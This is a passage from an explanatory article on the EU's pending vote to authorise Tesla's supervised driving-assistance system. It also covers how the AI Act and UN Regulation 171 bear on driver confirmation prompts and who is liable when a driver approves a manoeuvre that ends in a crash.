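The Dutch approval initially applied only in the Netherlands. Eleven other EU countries have since recognised it, most recently Italy on 19 November, though Italy still requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. A committee of national experts has to agree before the approval can apply across the EU. The committee met in June and October without voting on the request, and the draft agenda for its meeting on 15 December 2026 lists it "with possible vote".

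Approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France had been among the loudest critics of the system's speeding and driver monitoring, but its transport minister announced on 4 December that it would vote yes, according to Boursorama's *La France va soutenir l'autorisation de la technologie d'aide à la conduite*. The ministry based its decision on Tesla's changes and on tests of two cars by Utac, an independent testing organisation, as Boursorama's *La France favorable au système de conduite assistée de Tesla en Europe* reports. Germany has also promised its support.

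Even so, the result is not yet certain. If the 12 countries that allow the system all vote yes, along with France and Germany, that makes 14 states with about 62% of the population. Tesla would still need one more country and about 12 million more people, and Spain, Poland or Romania alone could provide both. Governments that recognise the system nationally aren't committed to voting yes, as Finland's transport agency has said publicly. But ETSC knows of no Article 39 request that the committee has rejected, and the Commission usually schedules a vote only when it expects a majority.

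If the committee rejects the request, the Netherlands must withdraw its approval within six months, and the national approvals based on it would end too. If the committee agrees, the Commission must try to bring UN Regulation 171 into line with what it has authorised. The vote could therefore affect every manufacturer, because an exemption for one company's car would become the starting point for general rules allowing cars to decide on manoeuvres in cities while drivers' hands are off the wheel.

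ETSC sees Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro, which the company designed to meet the 02 series without an exemption, as an alternative. ETSC opposed the 02 series, so the recommendation is slightly awkward, but it is consistent if ETSC considers those rules less bad than exemptions.

### How far the EU AI Act applies

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, seems to fit confirmation prompts closely. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. A prompt that drivers approve out of habit would be hard to defend under that standard.

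But Article 14 does not apply directly to cars. The Act exempts vehicles that need type approval, which have their own safety laws, from most of its requirements, including this one. Instead, it amends the vehicle approval law so that the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes certain further rules on AI in vehicles. For now, a driver who thinks a prompt provides no real oversight cannot rely on Article 14 against the carmaker.

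The nearest equivalent in force is UN Regulation 171, which requires that the messages for driver-confirmed manoeuvres "be designed to avoid driver overreliance or misuse". Manufacturers must satisfy the approval authority on this point before they sell the car. The regulation sets no numerical threshold, such as a minimum share of unsafe proposals that drivers must refuse in a test.

### Liability after an approved manoeuvre

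UNECE states that the driver remains responsible, whoever initiates the manoeuvre. A driver who approves a lane change would therefore be responsible if the car hit a motorcycle. Mütze questions whether this is fair to someone who has not been trained to supervise a machine and may not have chosen the manoeuvre.

A confirmation prompt weakens the driver's complaint because the driver could have said no, but how much it does so depends on the prompt. If the car showed an empty lane, gave the driver six seconds to respond and had made hundreds of good proposals before, a court could reasonably conclude that the manufacturer should have expected the driver's mistake.

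UNECE's statement also doesn't settle who pays, because the regulation covers what manufacturers may sell. National law governs compensation and criminal guilt. In Germany, for example, the registered keeper of a car is generally liable to an injured motorcyclist whether or not the driver was at fault, and the keeper's insurer pays. The driver's approval would matter more in a criminal case against the driver, or if the insurer tried to recover its money from the manufacturer.

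The manufacturer can also be liable under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect in the car contributed to the crash, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the motorcyclist because the driver mistakenly pressed "yes", although it may be able to recover part of the money from the driver under national law. If the driver is injured, their own carelessness can reduce their compensation.

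In August 2025, a jury in Miami assigned a third of the responsibility for a fatal 2019 Autopilot crash to Tesla and the rest to the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator. The crash did not involve a driver responding to a confirmation prompt, but the verdict shows that a manufacturer can be held partly responsible even when the driver admits to being careless.

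Much would depend on whether anyone could prove what happened. The onboard records in the two BlueCruise crashes were too short to capture an approval given six seconds before impact. Under the new EU directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, but this helps a claimant only if the evidence exists. A manufacturer that recorded the proposal, the driver's answer and where the driver was looking could show that a driver had approved without looking. The same data might also show that thousands of other drivers had done so and that the company knew.
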